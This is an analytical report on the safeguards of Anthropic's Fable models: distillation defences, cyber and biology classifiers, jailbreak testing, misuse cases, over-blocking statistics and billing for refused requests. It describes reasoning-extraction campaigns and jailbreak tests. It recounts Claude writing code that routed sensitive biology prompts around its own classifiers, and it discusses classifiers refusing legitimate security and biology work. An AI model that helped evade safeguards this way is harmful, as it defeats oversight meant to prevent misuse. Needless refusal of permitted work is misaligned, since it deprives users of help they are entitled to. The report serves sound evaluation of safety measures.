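Since a classifier cannot recognise most distillation requests from their text, Anthropic also tries to make the answers less useful for training. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, so a stolen transcript lacks many of the steps a student model would learn from. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that led to the model's reasoning. Attackers had used such edits to make the model reveal that reasoning. The restriction also applies to new customers who have harmless reasons to edit a conversation.

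One company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Anthropic's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but the company then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Blocking most attempts offers limited protection if an attacker can find one method that works and repeat it until the provider notices.

Lambert suspects that no provider can close these gaps completely without making its model less intelligent, because reasoning models have a deep-rooted tendency to write out their reasoning. If he is right, a provider has to choose between a better product and better protection against copying.

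When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers often exploited. Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive, and they enforce regional limits better than IP addresses do, since a proxy can hide a user's location. They are less effective against stolen API keys, because the accounts belong to genuine customers.

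The three US agencies suggested a more aggressive measure, in which providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, which could spoil the training data before the distiller notices. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers with no way to find out. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had planned to limit help with frontier AI development invisibly, but it switched to a visible fallback within days of an outcry.

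Cyber screening can also protect against distillation. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cyber skills but gave up because the cyber safeguards got in the way. Zhipu could still collect similar material elsewhere, and its staff turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

### Safety and commercial motives

Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety risk because it copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. A student model does not inherit the teacher's classifiers. Its developer could add others, but they would not screen the use of downloaded copies, and DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Zhipu all publish model weights.

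Anthropic also says it found in its own research that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. If this is right, blocking dangerous questions would not be enough to keep dangerous skills out of a copy. Anthropic benefits commercially from this conclusion, so independent confirmation would make the claim much stronger.

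The White House has also raised a concern about political bias rather than weapons. In an April memo, its science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillation can remove guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Providers also have a clear commercial motive to screen for distillation. Anthropic complains that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful abilities with a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them. Google says distillation attacks do not typically put average users at risk and treats them as a form of corporate espionage. Critics see a double standard. CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American AI companies for allegedly training models on their work without permission.

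However, distillation can harm ordinary users when a company secretly forwards their conversations. Anthropic says the traffic from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people. People who care little about Anthropic's profits still have that reason to want these campaigns stopped. Lambert makes a similar distinction. He has little sympathy for American companies if their Chinese rivals pay for answers and use the service as intended, even though the terms ban this.

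The safety benefit of screening for distillation depends on how much sooner copying would give a competitor dangerous abilities. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who attributes part of the rapid progress of Chinese models to theft through distillation. If he is right, slowing distillation could give defenders time to prepare. But if Chinese companies would soon reach the same level anyway, the screening mainly protects American companies' lead.

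The "frontier_llm" category is harder to defend on safety grounds because it restricts a type of work regardless of who does it. In the system card for Fable 5, which Lambert quotes, Anthropic says it fears speeding up other developers that may lack comparable safeguards, though it is unsure how severe the risk is. But a question about training infrastructure doesn't show how careful the developer is, so the classifier can block a cautious rival or a university as easily as a reckless company. The rule also leaves Anthropic free to use its own models for the same work.

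Lambert, who builds open models, called the original policy "market entrenchment" and said he could not trust the best available model in his own field. He argues that research outside the leading companies is important for safety. Other critics feared that the restrictions would keep academics from testing the model or doing AI research in the public interest, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the programmer Willison welcomed the end of the hidden limits but wanted Anthropic to drop the category.

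Some people in the AI safety community were more sympathetic to the policy. One participant in the discussion of the silent safeguards found it annoying but agreed that too many organisations are starting projects to build self-improving AI while relying heavily on existing models and disclosing little about safety. Limiting outside help to such projects could gain some time.

AI safety researchers can be blocked under both categories. Someone who studies whether a model's reasoning matches its actions may want to see its full reasoning, and someone who trains large models to study how dangerous behaviour arises needs training infrastructure. Anthropic says it measures few false positives in these categories, which is why it charges for the blocks. But its rules deliberately cover much of this work, so blocking a safety researcher may not count as a false positive.

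## How much misuse does broad screening stop, and how much legitimate work does it block?

In tests, Fable 5's classifiers stop nearly every openly dangerous cyber request, and getting around them seems to take skill and time. Nobody knows what share of real misuse they stop, because a provider cannot count the harmful requests it misses. The burden on legitimate users is easier to measure. At launch it was small on average, with a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, but testers who asked about biology or cybersecurity were refused almost every time.

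### Tests of the cyber safeguards

Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's four sets of cyber tasks, but the requests were undisguised. An attacker would disguise them, so Anthropic also reported several tests from before the June launch in which people or programs tried to get past the classifiers.

An outside partner that Anthropic does not name sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning a cyberattack, writing exploits and evading security software. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner used one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. A casual attacker would probably try those techniques first. But the result is weak evidence about new techniques, because a provider can prepare for known ones, and about attacks that develop over a long conversation, because these were single requests.

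Anthropic ran its own test of long conversations, in which an automated attacker had 400 turns to get the model to complete a short task related to hacking. The attacker could restart or go back a few steps whenever a classifier blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic warns that they do not represent real attacks. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks, which suggests that the attacker sometimes succeeded on the simple ones.

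Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, in which outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. If discoveries came at random and at a steady rate, a true rate of three per 1,000 hours would still produce no discoveries in 1,000 hours about 5% of the time. At that rate, one discovery would take 333 hours on average, which is less than a week's work for ten full-time testers. The bounty is good evidence that no universal jailbreak was easy to find, but it can't rule out one that a well-funded group would find. It is also weak evidence about narrower jailbreaks, such as the Amazon researchers' technique that led to the suspension of Fable 5 three days after launch.

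The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got further than the bounty hunters. In a brief first round of testing, it made progress towards a universal jailbreak for long, multi-step tasks. Anthropic did not say in its launch post how far the institute was from a working jailbreak, but a determined attacker would have more time than the institute had.

Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot completely prevent universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect an attacker before the method spreads. A critic quoted by SC Media similarly described the guardrails as "speed bumps rather than barricades", but doubted that they would stop attackers with enough time, money and motivation. Anthropic and the critic disagree mainly about whether the delay gives Anthropic enough time to notice the attack and respond.

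Anthropic commissioned tests of Fable 5.1 from two outside organisations and automated testing from the security company Gray Swan. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testers found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. "Critical" is the highest level on Anthropic's draft severity scale, so they may have found less serious jailbreaks.

### Misuse outside the laboratory

Anthropic's September threat report describes real cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. All the cyber cases in the report involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. These models have lighter screening, which on some older models did not block cyber requests at all.

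One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt it until they no longer did. Fable's published rules prohibit this kind of work.

The contrast between the models gives some support to the view that broad screening keeps attackers away from Fable, but the report covers nine months, and Fable was available for only three days in June and then from July. The report also includes only the misuse that investigators discovered. The espionage group did a great deal of damage without Fable, so screening the strongest model more heavily limits what attackers gain from that model but does not stop them from using others.

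The best-known biology case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, by identifying and selecting mutations that would help it spread and escape the immune system. Such research can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to work at a military institute.

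Anthropic says its classifier blocked every exchange associated with these requests. This happened before Fable 5 existed, so the result reflects the older, narrow weapons screening. Anthropic did not establish that anyone was trying to build a weapon. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that uncertainty about the researchers' aims was one reason the company withheld their names.

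The research continued after the block. The request had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the platform's operator was back within days. The operator then rerouted sensitive biology prompts to other companies' more permissive models and added a software test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the operator had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit the chikungunya group's later research papers, which emphasised the functions the altered virus had lost rather than any it had gained.

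In a second case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest models available. Anthropic says the classifiers on its stronger models forced the researcher to use these weaker ones, which it estimates gave little more than clerical help with analysis and planning. This supports guarding the strongest models most heavily, although the estimate is Anthropic's own.

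The classifiers let the remaining three biology cases through. In one, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The proposed research aimed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene, but the results could also help someone strengthen one. In the other two, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins and venom molecules, mostly for stated medical purposes. The narrow classifier let this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons.

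Fable's broader rules would probably have sent much of this work to a weaker model, since they cover virology, toxicology and molecular design. But they would also send a university laboratory's work on a painkiller there. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. So even among users Anthropic had reason to suspect, a rule that covers whole fields would mostly block harmless work.

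A classifier also has to be running to stop misuse. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's bioweapon classifiers did not cover 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Tests of how well a classifier resists jailbreaks don't apply to traffic it never screens.

### Why most blocks fall on harmless requests

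Misuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier blocks many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of which are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. (The second figure is the refusal rate that Anthropic measured for its weapons classifiers, used here as if every refusal were a mistake.)

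**harmful exchanges blocked = 0.95 × 100 = 95**

**harmless exchanges blocked = 0.0005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 5,000**

The classifier blocks about 53 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would barely change that share. For half the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from one in 2,000 to about one in 105,000.

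The assumed rate of misuse, one exchange in 100,000, is invented. Anthropic gave some indication of the real scale when it based a study of cyber misuse on 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. That is few for a service with so many users, but a single account can send thousands of requests, and the count leaves out everyone Anthropic did not catch.

Some of the 5,000 wrongful blocks are more disruptive than others. If a good substitute model answers the question instead, the user may lose almost nothing, but a refusal halfway through an automated job can waste hours.

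The 95% applies only to a single attempt. If an attacker rewords a request 20 times and each version has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier tends to treat similar wordings alike. A string of blocks may also draw attention to the account. An attack that takes many steps is harder still, because the attacker has to get each step past the classifier.

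Many more mistakes are acceptable in a system that only alerts reviewers than in one that blocks answers. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that since June, Anthropic has had Claude assess conversations for signs of harm immediately after answering. On Fable 5, these assessments find 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Applied to the 10 million exchanges above, a 1% rate would mean 100,000 false alarms. These would be a serious nuisance if each one blocked an answer, but the system only marks conversations for further investigation. The 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, so it does not count any harm that both systems miss.

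### Blocks per exchange and blocks per session

Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate for its weapons classifiers and its 5% fallback rate for Fable 5 look a hundredfold apart. But the first counts exchanges and the second counts sessions, and a long session gives the classifiers many chances to fire. If each exchange has the same independent chance p of a block, the chance of at least one block in a session of n exchanges is:

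**chance of a block in the session = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

The middle column of the table applies this formula to a rate of 0.05% per exchange. The last column gives the rate per exchange that would produce a block in 5% of sessions.

| Exchanges in the session | Chance of a block at 0.05% per exchange | Rate per exchange if 5% of sessions have a block |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.05% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.51% |
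| 100 | 4.9% | 0.051% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 0.005% |

If sessions average 100 exchanges, the two rates mean almost the same frequency of blocks, but if they average ten, Fable 5's classifiers would fire about ten times as often per exchange as the weapons classifiers did. Anthropic's launch post doesn't give an average session length, so readers can't convert one rate into the other from the post alone. The rates also cover different subjects, because the weapons classifiers did not screen cybersecurity or general biology.

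In practice, some users run into more blocks than others. A security analyst might see ten in an afternoon, while a novelist never sees one. A given number of blocks therefore affects fewer sessions than the formula predicts, but each affected session has more blocks on average.

Anthropic's 5% figure covers all fallbacks, including correct ones, and counts sessions rather than prompts. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief mistakenly called it a false positive rate of roughly 5% and said their team had seen significantly more blocks of legitimate security prompts. That experience does not contradict Anthropic's average, because a team that sends mostly security prompts should expect a much higher rate.

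### How often testers met a block

Several groups that compare AI models measured the blocks independently when Fable 5 came out in June. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected their results.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, found that about 8% of the tasks in its main index fell back to Opus 4.8. Most of these were science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, 9% of questions were refused. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

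Vals AI also calculated Fable 5's scores in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. If the scores differ only in how Vals AI counted the refusals, Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered about 38% of the test's questions after Fable 5's classifiers blocked them, so the classifiers blocked at least that share of an ordinary science exam.

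GPQA questions are hard, but the same figures show that Opus 4.8 could answer most of those it received, so a user with fallback switched on would have noticed little loss of accuracy. A developer without a fallback would have received no answer to more than a third of the questions.

Refusals were more common on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test in which models use tools to do long tasks, the testers reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, with some switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on diverted tasks. The gap may partly reflect difficulty, since the two groups contained different tasks. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks had been diverted, the overall pass rate would be about 21%, but the article gives 22.0%.

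These percentages don't show how often a typical customer is blocked, because science and difficult technical problems make up a much larger share of benchmarks than of everyday use. They are better evidence of how blocking affects people who work in the restricted fields. They also can't distinguish mistaken blocks from those Anthropic intended, since its rules at the time covered almost all biology.

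SecureBio's 4.7% for GPT-6 Astra on harmless biology requests is far lower, but OpenAI had never set out to block the whole field.

### Complaints from security researchers and biologists

Security professionals complained as soon as Fable 5 appeared. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research in IBM's X-Force security team, wrote that the model refused anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post, according to SC Media. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8.

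Lee's complaint is stronger evidence of false positives than Palmiotti's, because incident response counts as benign under the July rules. Much of Palmiotti's field falls under the high-risk rules, so Anthropic intends to block it. CSO suggested that the classifiers might be recognising the subject of cybersecurity rather than distinguishing attack from defence. The refusal rate that Vals AI measured on cyber questions supports this explanation.

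In July, the new classifier introduced after the Amazon report made the problem worse for some programmers, though Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase.

Biologists and people with ordinary health questions had similar trouble. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users saw benign requests trigger the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. The blocks became a running joke.

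Like the reports about Codex, these complaints cannot be used to estimate how often harmless work was blocked. They still deserve some weight because independent tests showed the same pattern and Anthropic had announced that the safeguards were stricter than it would like.

### The August and September corrections

Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards in August and its cyber safeguards in September, and gave one headline figure for each change. But it described each figure in more than one way, and the descriptions refer to different quantities.

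| Announcement | What fell | By how much | What Fable still sent to an Opus model |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 7 August, Fable 5 | Biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products, in its own tests | About 85% | Dual-use biology, including virology, toxicology and molecular design |
| 1 September, restating the August change | Classifier alarms on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine | 85% | Research and development in the life sciences |
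| 1 September, Fable 5.1 | Cyber false positives | 60% | Penetration testing, exploit generation and vulnerability scanning in binaries |
| 1 September, Fable 5.1 | Average cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | About 60% | The same |

In August, Anthropic described an 85% drop in all biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies the same figure only to harmless elementary-level questions, a much narrower claim because it excludes professional research.

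Suppose, as an invented example, that Fable 5 produced 1,000 biology fallbacks a day before the change, 900 on everyday questions and 100 on professional research. If everyday fallbacks fell by 85% and professional ones stayed the same, 135 everyday fallbacks and 100 professional ones would remain. The total would have fallen by about 77%, but a virologist doing research would have noticed no improvement. Professional research would also have risen from 10% of fallbacks to about 43%.

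The 60% cyber figure is ambiguous for a different reason. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic had been blocking a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests, and permitting some of them can remove many blocks without making the classifiers more accurate.

Anthropic measures the 60% cut for Claude Code against "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which may mean the stricter July version. As a hypothetical example, if the July classifier had raised interventions from 100 to 150, a 60% cut would leave 60, only 40% below the original level. The September system card does confirm that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch.

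The average number of interventions per session can also fall without helping more people. If a security engineer's interventions drop from ten in a session to four, a 60% improvement, the work still stops four times. Axios qualified the headline figure in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, writing that "some users" could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions.

Fable 5.1 still had a wide safety margin. According to the system card, Anthropic widened the margin because the model was better at cyber tasks, and Fable 5.1's safeguards remained more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, give an idea of how much the safeguards still hinder users. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two are the same model with different safeguards, so the safeguards probably account for much of the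 gap, although chance may play a part. The gap appeared even though Opus 4.8 completed the cyber tasks that Fable's safeguards diverted.

These corrections would not be worthwhile if they had let through much more misuse. In August, Anthropic checked that the retrained biology classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, and in September it had outsiders test the cyber safeguards. But alongside the 85% and 60% figures, it did not publish how many attacks were missed before and after the changes. The evidence that the changes helped legitimate users is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did not weaken protection.

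### Do blocks drive users to less guarded models?

Critics argue that broad screening can defeat its own purpose. If legitimate users tire of the blocks and move to a less guarded model, the provider loses customers and the chance to watch for misuse. Attackers can move too, so the classifier may only change which model they use.

The evidence about legitimate users is anecdotal. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. He is well placed to hear such complaints, but a routing company benefits when customers spread their work over several models. He also described what users wanted, not how many had left.

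Usage figures alone would not show whether blocks were driving customers away either. Between June and September, Fable customers also faced a suspension of more than two weeks, a new 30-day data retention rule and high prices, any of which could have made them leave. A better test would compare security and biology customers with customers in other fields, before and after each change to the classifiers. If blocks were driving customers away, those in security and biology should have left faster after June and returned faster once Anthropic narrowed the rules.

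The evidence is stronger for people Anthropic was trying to keep out, because it documents changes in their behaviour. The operator of the virology platform built automatic routing to more permissive models because its academic customers disliked Claude's blocks. The bird flu researcher used weaker Claude models instead. Zhipu switched from Fable to models its staff thought were less guarded. Anthropic is the source for all three accounts.

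These cases do not show that screening was pointless. If Anthropic's assessment is right, the bird flu researcher got less help than a stronger model could have given. A block protects only to the extent that the guarded model is better than the best alternative the user can reach. The platform operator was also evading regional restrictions, so the operator's customers are a poor guide to how a hospital or a software company would react to a blocked request.

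## What does a customer pay when a request is blocked?

What Anthropic charges for a blocked request depends on the category and on when the block comes. The customer may pay nothing, or may pay for the input and part of an answer. If another model then answers as a fallback, Anthropic charges separately for that answer. A biology block followed by a fallback can cost almost three times as much as sending the question directly to Opus. xAI lists a flat fee for some blocked requests. The OpenAI and Google documents discussed below don't make clear what customers pay.

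### When Anthropic charges for a block

When a classifier blocks a request before the model produces any output, Anthropic still charges for the input if the block is for biology, help with building competing AI models, or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The customer pays the refusing model's normal input price. Blocks at this stage are free if they are for cyber harm or "general harms" (other areas of the usage policy), or if they have no named category.

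If a request is blocked after the model has begun to answer, the customer pays for the whole input and for everything the model wrote before the block, whatever the category of the block. A cyber block is therefore free if the question triggers the classifier, but not if the first lines of the answer do. When a developer has set up a fallback and asked for the answer in one piece, Anthropic leaves the unfinished text out of the response but still charges for it.

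A fallback answer costs extra, at the rates of the model that writes it. Anthropic applies the same rules in its own apps.

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic did not charge for requests blocked before output, whatever the category. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) told developers this on 9 June in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had recently adopted the policy for all its production models. On 24 September, it resumed charging for the three categories above, and its developer guide still listed them in late November. The guide covers "Claude Fable models" without naming Fable 5.2, so the rules probably apply to that model too. Anthropic warns that the list may change as it measures its false positives.

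Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Someone who tries thousands of wordings now also pays for the ones that are blocked. Anthropic chose these three categories because it measures few false positives in them. This suggests that its cyber classifiers still produce too many false positives for it to charge for their blocks.

### A worked example

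Suppose a customer sends Fable 5 a 100,000-token request that needs a 2,000-token answer, without using a prompt cache. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 each cost $5 per million for input and $25 per million for output.

| What happens | Charge for Fable | Charge for Opus | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable answers | $1.10 | None | $1.10 |
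| Biology block before output, then Opus 5 answers | $1.00 | $0.55 | $1.55 |
| Cyber block before output, then Opus 4.8 answers | None | $0.55 | $0.55 |
| Block after 1,000 output tokens, then Opus answers | $1.05 | $0.55 | $1.60 |
| Reasoning-extraction block, no recommended fallback | $1.00 | None | $1.00, with no answer |

The total is $1.60 if Opus starts the answer again. If it continues a streamed answer instead, it reads 1,000 more tokens but writes 1,000 fewer, so the total is $1.58. With Fable 5.2, the charges for Fable would be a fifth lower.

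The cyber block halves the customer's bill only because the customer gets an Opus answer at the Opus price. The biology block costs the customer $1.00 more for an answer from the same tier of model.

Developers can easily miscount these costs. The main token count in a response covers only the model that wrote the final answer, so a program that relies on it would record only $0.55 for the biology case. A separate list covers every attempt, including free refusals, so a program that added up its tokens would record $1.55 for the cyber case, a dollar too much. To record both cases correctly, a program has to check the category of each refusal and whether the model had produced any output.

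The case in the last row of the table can become expensive when software sends the same prompt repeatedly. For example, the shop that asks Claude to fill in a "reasoning" field when sorting emails might send 10,000 emails a day to Fable 5, at 500 tokens each. If the classifier blocks them all, the shop pays $50 a day without getting any emails sorted.

### The expected cost for a team

The average cost of a request depends on how often the classifiers block the customer's work:

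**expected cost = (1 − p) × A + p × (b × I + O)**

Here p is the share of requests blocked, A the normal cost of a Fable answer, I the cost of the refused input and O the cost of the fallback answer. The value of b is 1 if Anthropic charges for the block and 0 if it does not. The formula assumes that every block comes before any output.

With the prices above and billed biology blocks, a team that meets a block on 5% of its requests pays:

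**0.95 × $1.10 + 0.05 × ($1.00 + $0.55) = $1.12**

For a biology team with 60% of its requests blocked, the average is:

**0.40 × $1.10 + 0.60 × ($1.00 + $0.55) = $1.37**

Both percentages are assumptions, not measured block rates.

If the blocks were free, as they are for cyber requests blocked before output, the averages would be $1.07 and $0.77. A security team's average cost falls as its block rate rises, because more of its answers come from the cheaper model.

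The biology team pays $1.37 per request, compared with $1.12 for the team with a 5% block rate, and gets far fewer Fable answers. For 1,000 requests it pays $1,370, including $600 for refused input, and Fable answers only 400 of them. Sending all 1,000 to Opus 5 would cost $550, so the biology team pays an extra $820, or $2.05 per Fable answer. The team with a 5% block rate pays about $0.60 extra per Fable answer.

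A biology team should therefore use Fable only where the better answer is worth that difference. If the team can predict which requests the classifier will block, it saves money by sending those directly to Opus 5.

### Fallback credit

In a long conversation, moving to another model can cost more than the new question, because the new model has to build its own prompt cache. At the June rates that Bricken and colleagues give, caching text costs 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. Reading cached text costs 10% of the normal price.

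When a 200,000-token conversation moves from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, writing a new five-minute cache would cost $1.25, while reading an existing one would cost $0.10. With fallback credit, Anthropic bills the retry as if the conversation had been on Opus all along, which saves the customer $1.15, or $1.90 with a one-hour cache.

The credit does not cancel the charge for the refused request, but caching reduces that charge. Anthropic bills a refused biology request like any other, so 200,000 tokens already in Fable's cache should cost $0.20 instead of $2.00. Users pay the full rate mainly for new material, such as a long scientific paper they have just attached.

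Customers get the credit automatically if they use Anthropic's built-in fallback or the fallback feature in its software kit. A developer who writes their own retry has to claim it. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a short code, called a token, that comes with the refusal. The developer has five minutes to send it back with the retry, from the same organisation and workspace, and the conversation, instructions and tools must match the refused request exactly. If Anthropic's system permanently rejects the code, the developer can retry without it and pay the full cost of the new cache.

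The credit also applies only to retries on certain models. If Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 refused the request, the retry must go to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. If Opus 5 refused it, the retry must go to Opus 4.8, and if Sonnet 5.5 refused it, to Sonnet 5. In June, the credit covered only retries of requests that Fable 5 had refused. Cloud customers also had access to it. According to AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, a refusal earns no credit if the original request read nothing from a cache.

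Claude Haiku 5.5 is an exception. Its refusals carry no credit, so the customer pays the full cost of writing the substitute model's cache. If the 200,000-token conversation moved from Haiku to Opus 4.8, the cache write would cost $1.25 instead of $0.10. That charge could exceed what the customer saved by choosing the smaller model.

Requests sent in a batch get no credit either. Built-in fallback does not work for batches, so the developer has to find the refused requests and resubmit them.

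A developer can also lose the credit in a rarer case, when the model has already used tools on Anthropic's servers before the block. The substitute model must then continue the partial answer to avoid running the tools twice. If the request requires a fixed output format that makes this impossible, the developer has to give up the credit, and a retry runs and bills the tools again.

### Follow-up messages and rate limits

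If a classifier blocked ten messages in a row in a biology conversation of 100,000 uncached tokens, the customer would pay $10 for the refused input on Fable 5. Anthropic's built-in fallback normally prevents this by keeping the conversation on the substitute model, Opus, for about an hour (sticky routing). The customer then pays $1.00 for one refusal, plus the price of the Opus answers.

Anthropic does not guarantee that a conversation will stay on the substitute model after a refusal (sticky routing), so a scientist who returns after a long break may pay for another refusal. Developers who write their own retries have to keep the conversation on the substitute themselves.

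The saving is also smaller when several AI agents work on one task. Bricken and colleagues explain that only the blocked agent switches to the substitute, while the others stay on Fable. If five agents each read the same 100,000-token virology file without a cache and were all blocked, the customer would pay $5.00 in total for refused input before any agent produced an answer.

Every blocked request, even one that isn't charged, also counts toward the customer's rate limit, the maximum amount of work a customer can send to a model in a given time. The substitute model has its own limit, so a team that sends Fable 1,000 requests an hour with a 60% block rate needs capacity for another 600 an hour on Opus. Without that capacity, the blocked requests go unanswered, and the team still pays for the biology refusals.

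### The justification for charging for biology

Anthropic's argument for charging for blocked requests holds only if the customer sent something its rules restrict. A low false positive rate supports that premise, but legitimate biologists can still pay for many blocked requests because the rules deliberately cover much of their work.

Suppose a toxicology institute sends 10,000 legitimate requests, and Anthropic's rules require blocking 6,000 of them. If the classifier blocks all 6,000 and wrongly blocks 1% of the other 4,000, it refuses 6,040 legitimate requests, of which 40 are false positives. At $1.00 for each refused input, the institute pays $6,040, including $40 for the false positives.

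Something like this probably happens in practice, since the help page that gives low false positive rates as the reason for the charge also advises professional biologists against using Fable 5 and 5.1.

Anthropic also describes the evidence for the charge differently on two pages. The developer guide refers to "low volumes of false positives", while the help page says that false positive rates are lowest in these categories. The volume could be low just because far fewer people ask about biology than about software. A biologist needs to know the false positive rate among biology requests, which neither page gives.

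Anthropic uses "false positive" loosely, which adds to the uncertainty. In August, it applied the term to legitimate biology users it had blocked on purpose. If it still counted them, a low false-positive figure would be hard to reconcile with its advice to professional biologists. For billing, it probably counts only blocks that the classifier's rules don't call for.

In September, Anthropic began charging for requests blocked before output, but it had already narrowed its biology rules in August, which counts in its favour. Understanding AI found that a day after Fable 5's launch, when these blocks were still free, "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a switch to the weaker model. Biologists can also avoid the charge by choosing Opus 5, but this is harder for someone whose work only sometimes involves biology, or whose AI agent opens a virology paper during a web search.

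The charge for blocked requests may do little to deter determined attackers. One company tested about 12,000 ways of extracting Claude's reasoning. If each request had contained 1,000 tokens and Fable 5 had blocked them all before output, the company would have paid $120. At 100,000 tokens per request, it would have paid $12,000, which a large AI developer could still afford. Some distillers used stolen payment cards, so someone else would have paid the charge.

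Anthropic could charge for blocked requests only after an account has had many of them. That would spare most researchers who are blocked occasionally, but attackers could spread their attempts over many accounts, as the distillation networks already do. A refund for vetted laboratories would be harder to abuse because Anthropic would know who was receiving it.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI

The table compares the published billing rules for blocked text requests. "Not stated" means that the documentation discussed here does not give a rule.

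| Provider | Blocked before output | Blocked during the answer | Date of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Input charged for biology, building competing AI models and reasoning extraction; otherwise free | Input and partial output charged | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | November 2026 |
| Google | Free if the request fails with a 400 or 500 error; otherwise not stated | Not stated | Undated |
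| xAI | $0.05 per request in the Responses API | Generation charged | October 2026 |

OpenAI charges by the number of tokens used, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. Read literally, this could include text that Astra writes but a second check blocks before the customer sees it.

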